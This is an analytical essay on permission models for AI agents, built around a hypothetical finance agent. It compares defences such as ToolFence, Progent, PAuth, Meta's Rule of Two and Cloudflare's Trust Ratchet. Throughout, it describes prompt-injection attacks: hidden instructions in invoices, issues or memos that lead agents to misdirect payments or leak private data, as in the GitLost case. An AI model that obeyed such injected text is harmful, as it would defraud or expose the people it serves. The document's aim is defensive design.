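If every edit gets the same supervision, the company must review either all of them or none. To review only the changes to bank details, it needs a rule that distinguishes between fields of a record. In this example the rule saves $964 a month, not counting the labour of writing and maintaining it.

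Two systems may also hold the same data. If the reporting database copies the supplier table every night, an agent with no access to the supplier records can still read every supplier's account number in the database. The company would have to notice the copy and restrict it separately.

A system's boundary may depend more on what a company bought than on risk. Suppose the furniture company replaced its three applications with one business suite with a single login and set of access controls. The finance agent would go from three trust levels to one, although its forecasts, edits and payments would be as risky as before. The operator could treat each module of the suite as a separate system, but it would then be drawing the boundaries itself, according to risk.

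### Google's case for checking each action

In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work on security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, argue that companies should stop granting trust to a whole application and instead decide on each action on each resource. Their example is a shared document store, which may hold a public brochure next to a takeover plan. They argue that BeyondCorp, Google's earlier scheme of device tiers, was based on the assumption that users were people working at human speed. Agents make far more requests, combine information from many files, and may hold all the permissions of the person they work for.

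The main example is SalesGenie, an invented agent that may read sales reports. An employee who handles financial services clients in the Northeast prompts the agent, which then tries to query a secret strategy document in Google Drive. An application-level check lets the request through because the employee and the agent both have valid identities, an authorised machine and permission to read sales reports.

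Checking the document itself leads to a different result. The document has the highest sensitivity rating, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. Policy requires a relevant work assignment to open such files, and the employee has none. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it. If they can't do this, and a slower automated review finds signs of data theft in their recent activity, the software restricts their access more severely.

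The SalesGenie case shows how an application can be too coarse a unit. It supports the rest of the design less well, in which AI infers what each employee is working on and how sensitive each file is, because an ordinary list of who may open the document would also have stopped SalesGenie if the list had been kept accurate.

Valente and Zalewski report no measurements of how often their checks stop abuse or interrupt legitimate work. In *Going Beyond Zero*, their colleagues Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved abuse detection, but they give no figures and promise implementation data in later papers.

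Other companies can't yet adopt the whole design. Valente and Zalewski want a standard way to label each request with the agent, the person and the task behind it. They also want online services to let a customer's software decide whether to allow each action. Without that, a company depends on whatever permissions each service offers.

### One payment under five rules

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by its operation, target and arguments, and by the people and agents behind it. An operator can write rules about any of these. The table shows rules the furniture company might apply when an employee asks the finance agent to pay invoice 2107, a $5,000 bill from a timber supplier.

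| Unit | Rule | A wrong payment that could still go through |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The agent may use the payment service, and a person approves each change | Any payment that the person approves without noticing the error |
| Kind of action | The agent may read balances and prepare payments alone, and may release payments after approval | Any payment that the person approves without noticing the error |
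| Resource | The agent may create payments to the timber supplier | $50,000 to the timber supplier |
| Contents of the call | The agent may release payments of up to $10,000 to accounts on an approved list | $9,000 to a different approved supplier |
| Task | The agent may pay the total on invoice 2107 to the account on file for the supplier named on it | $5,000 for a false invoice |

### Rules for kinds of action

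The smallest change to a per-system level is for the operator to set a separate level for each kind of action, such as reading, editing, sending messages, spending money and deleting. To sort the harder cases, the operator can ask whether the agent could reverse the action itself. An agent that marks a supplier as inactive can mark it active again, but one that deletes the record needs somebody to restore a backup. If one call does two things, such as releasing a payment and emailing the supplier, the stricter level should apply.

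These kinds of action are the same on every system, so the operator can write "a person approves every deletion" once for the whole company. But they describe only what the agent does, and the risk also depends on what it acts on. Changing a phone number and changing a bank account number are both edits, so this approach doesn't solve the problem with the supplier records.

### Rules for resources

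*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as an action on a resource and arranges resources in a hierarchy, like folders on a computer. Permission to read a calendar for 2026 covers every month and day of that year, but permission can also be limited to a single month, such as June.

Each application supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. If the agent asks for the events in July, the function returns "read, July 2026". AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds from the ones the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing is left over. If the agent only has permission to read June's events, AC4A refuses the call.

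The same permissions apply when the agent uses the calendar through a web browser. AC4A covers the parts of the page that the agent may not see or click. If an operator restricts only direct calls from software, the agent may be able to get around the restriction by using the web page.

For the supplier records, the hierarchy could place contact details and bank details separately under each supplier. The finance agent could have permission to edit contact details, and an employee could grant permission for each change to bank details. The employee would have to withdraw that permission afterwards, because AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them. Otherwise the agent could change the same supplier's bank details again a month later.

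Limits on amounts fit this model badly. To let an agent check out only for purchases under $200, the application would need a separate resource, such as "checkout under $200". Sharma and Grossman plan to add conditions on values, but the framework they describe doesn't have them.

AC4A also lets whoever writes the hierarchy choose the boundaries. A calendar's function can request permission for exactly 46 days or round the request up to two whole months. A permission covers anything a developer later adds below it in the hierarchy. If the software vendor put a new field for tax numbers under contact details, the finance agent could edit it immediately. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped to a resource stays visible to the agent.

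### Rules for the contents of a call

Permission to send money does not specify who may receive it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker hides text in other material, instructing the agent to pay $100 to a different account. The tool and the amount match the user's request, so a rule that checks only those would allow the payment.

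The simplest defence is a rule with a condition on the values in the call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of such rules. Rules that forbid a call take effect before rules that allow one, and any call that matches no rule is blocked. The furniture company could write the fourth rule in the table this way, with one condition on the amount and another on the recipient.

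That rule would stop a payment to an attacker's account, unless the account was on the approved list. It wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong supplier, because every supplier is on the list. ToolFence can require a value to come from a particular source, and treats each argument in one of three ways:

- It must match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record that the operator fixed in advance.
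- It must come from a named field in the output of a named tool.
- The agent may choose it freely, because it doesn't affect who gets money or data.

For invoice 2107, the recipient would have to come from the account number field of the supplier records, and the amount from the total field of the invoice. ToolFence also limits how often the agent can use a permission. With a limit of one, the agent couldn't pay the same invoice twice.

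A language model writes these rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. Ordinary software then checks each call. If the agent needs a tool that isn't in the rules, a separate model decides whether the task requires it.

The checks can still miss some mistakes. ToolFence accepts a value if it appeared in the output of the right tool during the session. If the finance agent had looked up ten suppliers that morning, the rule might accept any of their account numbers.

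### Permission for a single task

A fixed limit, however detailed, can't specify which payment a user wants. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that a spending cap of $500 shouldn't allow an agent to pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100. Splitting the permission into finer ranges doesn't help much, because the right amount may depend on something the agent has yet to look up, as when a user asks it to pay a quarter of a credit card balance.

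Their system, PAuth, derives the permission from the user's request. For invoice 2107, it would work like this:

1. The employee writes "Pay the total of invoice 2107 to the account we have on file for its supplier" and signs the request digitally. The reporting database, the supplier records and the payment service each receive a copy.

2. A language model at the payment service translates the request into a short program. Other software works out from this program which payment the service should expect. The model sees only the request and descriptions of the tools, so text hidden in an invoice can't influence it.

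3. The agent looks up the invoice. The reporting database returns the total, $5,000, with a digital signature and a note of the query that produced it. The supplier records return the account number in the same way.

4. The agent asks for the payment and attaches both signed values. The payment service checks the signatures and compares the payment with the one it expected. If they match, it releases the money without asking anyone. If the agent asks for $5,001 or names another account, the service asks the employee first.

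This gives more protection than a person who approves payments by reflex, but all three systems need access to a language model and must read the employee's request. Sharma and colleagues put the average model cost at 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task. They also suggest that an intermediary could do the checking for services that don't support PAuth, but the company would then have to trust the intermediary.

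A person can also set permissions for each task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports an experiment in which each task came with a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources that the model could not expand. One comparison used a broad token that specified its recipient, task and expiry date but did not limit actions or resources.

### How the mechanisms perform in tests

All the results for ToolFence and Progent on AgentDojo and other standard benchmarks come from their designers' own tests. ToolFence's figures are for the model Qwen3-max, and Progent's are for GPT-4o. The ASB benchmark covers ten kinds of agent and includes attacks that plant false memories. MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps.

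| Mechanism | Benchmark | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% and 64.3% |
| ToolFence | ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% and 67.2% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% and 65.4% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% and 61.1% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Reported as similar |
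| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Reported as similar |

How much Progent helps depends on how well the model resists attacks by itself. In AgentDojo, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. The proportional reduction is large, but Progent prevents far fewer attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 than on GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to see which ones mattered. Without the checks on sensitive arguments, attack success on ASB rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. This is the most direct evidence that permission to use a tool is too coarse. The checks barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, which was 44.3 percent with them and 45.0 percent without them.

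Removing the option to add missing permissions during a task hardly changed attack success, but the share of tasks completed fell to 35.8 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for an agent with no protection. Finer rules can therefore prevent a lot of useful work if they leave out steps the task needs and nobody can correct them.

A separate test suggests an even larger gap between permission for a tool and permission for a particular use of it. Of 285 unauthorised requests, a rule about which tool the agent could use stopped only 31. Rules about the source of values stopped another 23, rules about the stage of the task stopped 113, and limits on the number of uses stopped 113 more. But Li and colleagues had deliberately added repeated requests and requests made at the wrong stage, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind of violation happens in practice.

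Finer rules may not be able to stop requests like the last five that got through. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the number because it came from the user. The furniture company would face the same problem if an employee copied an account number from a fraudulent letter into a request.

ToolFence still has a serious weakness against AgentLAB's long attacks, nearly three in ten of which succeeded when it was protecting Qwen3-max. An attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looks necessary for the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions may then approve it.

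Progent's results also depend on who writes its rules. When a model generated them, 3.9 percent of ASB attacks succeeded, often because the attacker's tool closely resembled one the task needed. No attacks succeeded when people wrote the rules knowing which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes writing such rules, and that hostile text could lead Progent to loosen its rules during a task. Progent can require approval for any change that adds permissions, but in its main tests, all of these changes were approved automatically.

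Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about each one. It let all 100 tasks through without a question, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 29 tasks led to a question. In one of these, the agent was told to update the user's rent payment but wasn't given the new amount.

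A company's requests may often be vague in the same way. "Pay whatever is due this week" leaves the payment service to work out which invoices count. PAuth might manage this if the due dates are in the reporting database. If they are in letters that the agent has to interpret, the payment service can't predict the result and will ask an employee.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on two tasks but don't report attack success rates or measure lost work. In one, an agent tries to read and delete the history of a game of tic-tac-toe. In the other, it books a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A let the agent read June in the calendar but not July, and wouldn't let it book a flight or read a credit card without separate permission. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstrations show that AC4A can enforce permissions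 across real websites but not how often those permissions would block agents.

None of these tests compares finer rules with a trust level for each system. The nearest comparison is between ToolFence and a coarser defence that chooses which tools an agent may use for a task but doesn't check what the agent does with them. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, the coarser defence cut attack success to 1.5 percent, compared with 0.0 percent under ToolFence. But the agent completed only 48.3 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 64.3 percent under ToolFence.

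That result partly reflects which attacks the benchmark includes. The attacker misuses a tool that the task already needs in only 85 of the study's 609 AgentDojo cases. An attacker who knew that a company restricted only its agent's choice of tools would concentrate on attacks of that kind.

### Levels as a default and an upper limit

A defender of per-system levels can accept all of this and still keep the levels. On this view, a system's level is the default when no other rule applies and the upper limit on what the agent can do there. The operator adds finer rules only where the actions on a system differ enough to need them.

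The mechanisms above allow such a limit. Progent lets an organisation write general rules that stay fixed across all tasks, and no rule generated for a particular task can permit something that a general rule forbids. But if a general rule explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the rules for the task. An operator who wanted a level to act as an upper limit would therefore have to write it as a list of prohibitions, because a general rule allowing payments would switch off the finer rules for payments.

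Valente and Zalewski likewise keep a layer of fixed rules beneath their AI-driven checks, partly because it is hard to verify in advance what a fully dynamic policy will allow. Sharma and colleagues think a spending cap and a task-scoped grant serve different purposes, and expect companies to use both.

A cap is useful because a task-scoped grant authorizes whatever was requested, even if the request is the result of fraud. Suppose a fraudster who claims to be the company's director persuades an employee to request a payment of $400,000. PAuth would make sure that the agent paid exactly the requested amount to the requested account. A level that capped the agent's payments at $10,000 would block the payment.

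The level is also useful as a default for actions that have no rule yet. If the supplier records system gains a new function, a default of "a person approves every change" lets the agent use it under supervision until somebody writes a rule for it. Refusing unknown actions is safer but interrupts more work, and permitting them, as AC4A does with unmapped parts of web pages, is riskier.

How much work this saves depends on how many systems need finer rules. All three of the finance agent's systems need at least one, because the reporting database contains salaries, the supplier records contain bank details, and the payment service handles payments of very different sizes. But the company may also have a delivery calendar, a product catalogue and a store of assembly instructions, for which one trust level each would probably be enough. No study cited here measures how common such systems are.

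The operator can find the others by listing the actions an agent could take on a system and asking whether any two need different supervision. If so, the operator needs a finer rule for that system, or must supervise every action there as closely as the riskiest one requires. Supervising everything that closely can make sense on a system the agent rarely uses. If the agent made ten supplier edits a month, reviewing them all would cost $25, which is probably worth paying to avoid maintaining a separate rule for bank details.

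### When the level becomes redundant

If an agent needs permission from both its level on a system and the finer rules, it can make only the calls that both allow. When the level allows every call that the finer rules allow, the operator could remove the level without changing what the agent can do.

A trust level for the payment service can be redundant if the operator writes a rule for every permitted action and blocks everything else. Suppose the rules let the finance agent read balances and release payments of up to $2,000 to approved suppliers. A level that caps payments at $10,000 then has no effect, and it could mislead an auditor into thinking that the agent can make payments of $9,000.

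When a model generates rules for each task, the operator can't inspect them in advance, so it can't know that they will all stay within the trust level. The level could still stop a mistaken grant, even if it made no difference to the thousand correct ones before it. It could help in a similar way when different departments write the rules, since one of them might make a mistake.

A level that no longer limits access may still determine how closely people supervise the agent. If the finer rules also specify which payments need approval and how often staff check the log, the level no longer has any effect. The operator could then drop the level for that system and keep only the global ceiling, which would still let the operator stop the agent everywhere at once.

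## Damage that comes from combining systems

Per-system trust levels and most of the finer rules in the previous section judge an agent's actions one system or one call at a time. According to premise 5, that is enough, so if the furniture company is right to trust its finance agent at one level on the supplier records and right to trust it at another on the payment service, it is right to grant both together.

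### Harm from permissions that are each acceptable

The finance agent can read the prices each customer pays in the reporting database, and it can edit supplier records without approval. Suppose each supplier record has a notes field that the supplier can read through a web portal. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent copies the price list into that supplier's notes. The agent's trust levels permit both the reading and the editing. Staff may catch the edit in their daily sample, but the supplier may have read the list by then.

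In the earlier example, leaking these prices would cost $500,000. The agent could cause that loss only because it had access to both the database, which held the prices, and the supplier records, which gave it a way to send them out.

Payments can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company also lets the agent create suppliers. Acting on a forged letter, the agent creates a supplier with the forger's bank account and prepares a payment of $8,000. The employee who approves payments compares the account number with the one in the supplier records. They match, because the agent entered both. The supplier records stopped being an independent check on payments once the agent could add to them.

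Many companies call a supplier to confirm new bank details. If the agent has already replaced the supplier's phone number at a fraudster's request, the call reaches the fraudster. The $10 allowed in the previous section for a wrong phone number would then be far too low.

### Segregation of duties

Accountants have long had a rule, called segregation of duties, that divides a transaction among several people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and conceal it. Typically, different people authorise a payment, record it and handle the money. The rule also stops one employee from both adding suppliers to the books and paying them, because that person could invent a company and send it money.

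*Federal Internal Control Standards*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), includes segregation of duties among the control activities that managers design. Finance software can enforce much of this separation automatically, according to AGA (2026), an association for government finance workers. An office that can't divide the work can add a compensating control. *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules*, from the Washington State Auditor's Office, describes one in which a second person traces the key information in a report back to its supporting documents. The furniture company could do the same by having its reviewer compare the account number with a signed contract that the agent can't edit.

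As a rule about permissions, segregation of duties is a constraint on pairs. Let *P*(*a*) be all the permissions that agent *a* holds on every system, and let *C* be a list of forbidden pairs. For every pair {*p*, *q*} in *C*, the agent may hold *p* or *q* but not both:

{*p*, *q*} ⊄ *P*(*a*)

Separate limits for each system can't forbid only a combination of permissions. On the four-level scale from earlier, an agent at level 2 or 3 can make changes. Suppose the company forbids any agent to make changes on both the supplier records and the payment service. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, this rule forbids four and allows 12. To enforce it with a separate maximum for each system, the company has to cap every agent at level 1 on one of the two. That leaves 2 × 4 = 8 combinations, so the company loses four that it considers safe.

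The company could still choose a safe combination for each agent by hand, but the list of levels wouldn't record why it was safe. Suppose the finance agent has level 3 on the supplier records and level 1 on the payment service. A manager who looks only at the payment service might later have good evidence for raising the agent to level 2 there, and break the rule without noticing.

A single level for the whole agent is even worse at segregating duties. The company needs one agent that can create suppliers but not pay them, and another that can pay suppliers but not create them. Minimum levels can't produce that pair, for the same reason they couldn't separate the payroll agent from the payment agent. The company needs either separate levels or categories to segregate duties.

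A looser rule would let one agent both add suppliers and pay them, but forbid it to pay a supplier it had added. This interrupts less work, but the supplier records must store who created each entry, and the payment service must check that field.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Some combinations are dangerous only when three things come together, and a list of forbidden pairs misses those. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit of this kind. It draws on the "lethal trifecta" that the software developer Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send data out. Meta's three properties are slightly broader:

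- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session: it takes in text that could be hostile, it can reach something valuable, and it can send data out or take actions that could do harm. The attack that Meta wants to prevent uses all three in that order, so removing any one of them stops it.

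Meta illustrates this with an email assistant. An attacker sends it a message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's private mail. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. They can run the assistant in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. Or they can restrict C by having a person check each draft, or by allowing messages only to trusted recipients.

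The rule has three exceptions. An agent that needs all three properties may work under supervision, with a person's approval or another reliable check. It may start a new session with an empty context, which removes any hostile text from the old one. It may also change properties during a session, but only in one direction. For example, an agent could browse the web with A and C, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

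### The Rule of Two applied to the finance agent

If the finance agent does each of its jobs in a separate session, the rule gives these results:

| Job | Untrusted input (A) | Sensitive access (B) | Changes or messages (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash forecast | Suppliers' invoices | Bank balances | None | The agent may work alone |
| Supplier letters | Suppliers' letters | Suppliers' bank details | Edits to records | A person must approve the edits |
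| Payments | Suppliers' invoices | Payment service | Payments | Acceptable, because a person approves each payment |

The forecast involves untrusted input even though the agent reads only an internal database, because that database holds copies of documents that outsiders wrote.

The company lets the agent edit supplier records alone and checks a sample afterwards, which seemed reasonable when it considered that system by itself. Under the Rule of Two, this is a problem because the agent has all three properties and a later check doesn't interrupt the attack. On the earlier figures, approving every edit would cost $1,050 a month.

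The company could try to remove a property instead. If an employee typed the changes from each letter into a form, the agent would no longer read untrusted text, but the employee would be doing most of the work. If the agent could see and edit only contact details, it would arguably lose property B, although the phone call example shows that contact details aren't harmless.

Separate sessions help only if nothing hostile passes between them. If the agent saves notes from the letters and reads them the next day before preparing payments, an instruction hidden in a letter can reach the payment session through the notes.

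The rule also doesn't distinguish between minor and serious changes. Correcting a postcode and paying $400,000 both count as C, so the operator has to judge the difference. Meta adds that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. An agent that reads only trusted documents could still create a duplicate supplier by mistake and pay it, which segregation of duties would prevent but the Rule of Two wouldn't.

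Reflexive approval weakens the exception for human review, as Meta concedes, and many companies don't ask for approval at all. In a survey of 800 IT leaders, a quarter said their organisations require a person to review high-risk AI actions, down from 40 percent six months earlier. The figures come from ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, written by a co-founder of JumpCloud, which sells access-management software. The article recommends requiring approval for changes to suppliers' bank details.

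### Permissions that shrink during a task

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model (2026), described by Matt Silverlock, generalizes the one-way change into a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet. The operator lists in advance the events, such as reading confidential data, that should remove some of an agent's permissions. When one occurs, the software withdraws those permissions for the rest of the task. If the agent holds the set *K* before an event and the policy withdraws the set *R*, the agent holds *K* \ *R* afterwards. Nothing that happens during the task can add permissions to the set.

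Unlike a per-system level, the ratchet makes what the agent may do on one system depend on what it has read on others.

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the company's ledgers, and posts a summary to the finance team's messaging channel. It can also open a support case with the processor when something goes wrong.

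| Permission | At the start | After the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Yes | No |
| Open a support case with the processor | Yes | No |
| Read the two ledgers | Yes | Yes |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | Yes | Yes |

1. A scheduler starts the task. The agent gets the four permissions for ten minutes, with a credential that works only for this task. The software that passes on its tool calls, called the harness, holds the key needed to use the credential, and the model never receives it.

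2. The agent requests the report. Policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back while the agent loses its two routes to the processor. The harness stops any work already under way that relies on them, and the network closes the connections. Only when every component has confirmed the change does the model receive the report.

3. The agent reads the ledgers. An attacker has hidden text in one of the memos, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness rejects the call because that permission is gone. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network refuses the connection.

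The summary is the only remaining way to send data out. It can contain only a status and numerical totals, and it can go only to the finance channel. It has no field for free text, so an attacker can't use it to send an account history.

The agent loses the routes before it sees the confidential data, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising the hidden instruction.

### What the ratchet costs and what it misses

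Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will block harmless work as well as attacks, especially while the operator's classifications are coarse. This happens in his own example, where the agent may open a support case for defined exceptions but loses that permission as soon as the report arrives, before it can compare the report with the ledgers. If it then finds that the processor has underpaid the company by $3,000, it can't open a case, though it could presumably still report a failed download.

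Nobody can restore the permission during the task, even by approving the request. The company has to start a new task, isolated from the old one. If the details of the discrepancy are confidential, the new task also starts with restricted permissions, unless somebody with the authority first lowers the details' classification. This may be a minor inconvenience if a real discrepancy comes up once a month, but it could remove most of the benefit of using an agent that corresponds with suppliers about their invoices all day.

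The ratchet can't stop a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, an overly permissive output format, or a route the software doesn't cover. Cloudflare presents the model as a reference architecture and gives no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much work it interrupts.

Restrictions that end with the task are poorly suited to segregation of duties. An operator could withdraw an agent's permission to make payments after it creates a supplier, but the agent could create the supplier on Monday and pay it in a new task on Tuesday. To prevent that, the company has to either never give one agent both permissions, or record who created each supplier so that it can block the same agent from paying it.

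### Public input and private data in one agent

A July 2026 demonstration showed the same kind of combination in a commercial product, GitHub's Agentic Workflows. GitHub is a service where developers store code in repositories, and Agentic Workflows lets an agent respond to events such as a new issue (a public report of a bug or request). SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Noma tested an agent that could read public issues, post public comments, and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. They posted an issue with instructions for the agent, which then published a file from a private repository in a public comment.

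Each permission had an ordinary use. An agent that answers issues has to read them and reply, and it may give better answers if it can consult the organisation's other code. Together, these permissions give it all three of Meta's properties. The operator also had to choose this combination because, according to GitHub's documentation, a workflow can't read other repositories without a token that has access to them.

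InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that the private repository was "never a security boundary", only an organisational one that worked while every reader was an employee. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, points out that the agent did only what it was authorised to do. Kiteworks adds that GitHub later updated its documentation, although Noma considers the underlying design flaw unresolved.

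The case is a demonstration by researchers, so it doesn't show how often attackers succeed. But private data can reach public pages on a large scale. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. An agent needs only access to private data (B) and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C) to publish something confidential by mistake, and Meta's rule permits that pair.

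GitHub Next has since described an input filter in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. An operator sets a minimum level of trust for the text an agent may see. At one setting, the agent sees only content that the organisation's members and collaborators wrote or endorsed. This would hide a stranger's issue, but an agent whose job is to answer strangers can't use that setting.

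The filter can't prevent leaks between repositories, as GitHub Next acknowledges. The underlying security model has a rule that could. Every item carries a set of secrecy tags that show which private sources it came from, and every agent carries the tags of the private sources it may read. With *S*(*a*) for the agent's tags and *S*(*r*) for the item's, the secrecy part of the rule is:

- The agent may read *r* only if *S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*).
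- The agent may write to *r* only if *S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*r*).

A public comment has no tags, but an agent cleared to read a private repository has at least one. The agent's tags therefore can't be a subset of the comment's, so the software would block the post. GitHub's software already tracks these tags but doesn't yet use them to block anything.

Tags save the operator from listing dangerous pairs of systems. A company with 30 systems has 30 × 29 = 870 ways to read from one system and write to another, but the operator only has to tag the data in 30 systems. This rule again blocks some harmless work. For example, an agent with access to one private repository couldn't post any public comment, even about something unrelated.

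### What separate levels still contribute

Premise 5 is false, but that isn't a reason to give each agent a single trust level. An agent with one high level can also combine everything that level allows. For example, an agent in AWS's top tier has full access, so it could read the price list, edit the supplier's notes and pay the supplier.

Separate levels make it easier to break up a dangerous combination, because the operator can lower the agent's level on one system without changing the others. If the company stops the finance agent from editing supplier records, the agent can still write forecasts and prepare payments. The levels don't show which combinations to avoid, so the operator has to keep that information in a separate rule and check it whenever a level rises or a system gains a new function, such as a supplier portal.

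For the furniture company, such a rule could be short. It might forbid any agent to both create and pay suppliers, and bar any agent that has read customer prices from writing to a field that outsiders can see. The company would then need both the rule and separate levels, although categories or a plain list of permissions could replace the levels.

### One agent for each system

The company could instead split the finance agent into three: a reporting agent that reads the database, a supplier agent that edits records, and a payment agent that releases money. Each would use only one system, so its per-agent level *L*(*a*) would equal its per-system level *L*(*a*, *s*). The company would no longer have to choose between per-agent and per-system levels, but it would have to decide what the agents may pass to each other.

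If the supplier agent and the payment agent exchange ordinary text, separating them gives little protection. The supplier agent could read a hidden instruction in a letter and pass it to the payment agent as part of a request. AWS's rule of running delegated work at the lowest tier in the chain might stop the resulting payment, but it would also stop legitimate ones.

A narrow format works better. The supplier agent could send the payment agent only an invoice number, and the payment agent would use ordinary software to look up the total and the account. An invoice number can't carry a price list or an instruction to pay someone else.

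Splitting the permissions between two agents still doesn't stop a payment to an invented supplier. The supplier agent reads a forged letter and creates the supplier, then the payment agent receives a forged invoice and pays the account on file. Neither agent held both permissions, but together they did what the original agent would have done. Segregation of duties works among people because the second person can notice something odd and would usually have to be persuaded to join a fraud. A payment agent that sees only an invoice number can't notice much, and one that sees the letter may also be fooled, especially if both agents run on the same model. The company still needs a person, or a check against an independent source, to confirm a new supplier's account before using it.

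In the GitHub case, the public issues and the private files were on the same service, so an organisation with one agent for GitHub and another for email would have had the same leak. The operator has to divide the work by who can write the input and who may see the data, which may mean using two agents on one system.

### Permissions that combine across several agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding such combinations before a company deploys its agents. The method covers what an agent can do itself and what it might get other agents to do.

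It starts with a tree of the company's resources. The root is the whole company, divisions branch from it, and individual resources are the leaves. Two resources are far apart if the smallest unit that contains both is near the root. If that unit is at depth *D*, the distance between them is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *F* runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources in different parts of the finance department are 1.75/32 ≈ 0.055 apart. One in finance and one in engineering are 1.75/8 ≈ 0.219 apart.

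The method then draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if two conditions hold. First, *U* can write to something that *V* reads, or the two can exchange messages. Second, their permissions span a distance of at least θ, a threshold that the operator chooses. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because a reply can carry a hidden instruction as easily as a request can.

An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that can be done by the agents it reaches by following the arrows. A company satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

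- No agent's effective autonomy spans a distance greater than a set budget.
- The operator has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents form a pattern that Parisel calls collusion.

Collusion doesn't require intent, and it follows one of three patterns. In the first, an agent can approve another agent's access and also influence what that agent does. In the second, an agent can influence the agent that approves its access. In the third, linked agents can together reach two areas the company wants to keep apart, such as finance and software production. If an agent can approve its own access, the method reports a separation-of-duty problem instead of collusion.

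Parisel tests the definitions on an invented company with ten agents and 18 resources, arranged to produce six cases. In one, an agent that handles wire transfers can also authorise another agent's access to a software release. Both agents stay within the distance budget, so checking each one separately reveals no problem, but the method flags the pair. The example shows that the definitions can distinguish the six cases. Parisel doesn't apply them to a real company or measure how many dangerous combinations they miss or harmless ones they flag.

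The distance measure could miss the furniture company's main problem. Suppose the company's supplier records and payment service are in different parts of the finance department, about 0.055 apart. With the threshold of 0.219 from Parisel's example, the method would draw no arrow between the supplier agent and the payment agent, so it would find no collusion between them. To catch this, the company would have to lower the threshold, which would add arrows to review. The measure also doesn't account for what an agent does to a resource, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero.

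### What it costs to split the work

Splitting agents up creates more connections to check. A company with *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, because *U* influencing *V* is different from *V* influencing *U*. Three agents have 6 pairs and 20 have 380. If the company from premise 6 replaced its 20 agents with a separate agent for every job on each of 30 systems, it could have 600 agents and 359,400 pairs. Software can compare their permissions quickly, but people have to maintain the information it uses and decide which of the connections it finds are acceptable.

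The company could instead have one shared agent for each system, which would mean 30 agents and 870 pairs. Each agent would then serve employees with different permissions. Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that works for Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the agent uses Alice's data to summarise a discussion and Bob then asks about that discussion, the answer may reveal something he shouldn't know. If the agent uses only data that both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end.

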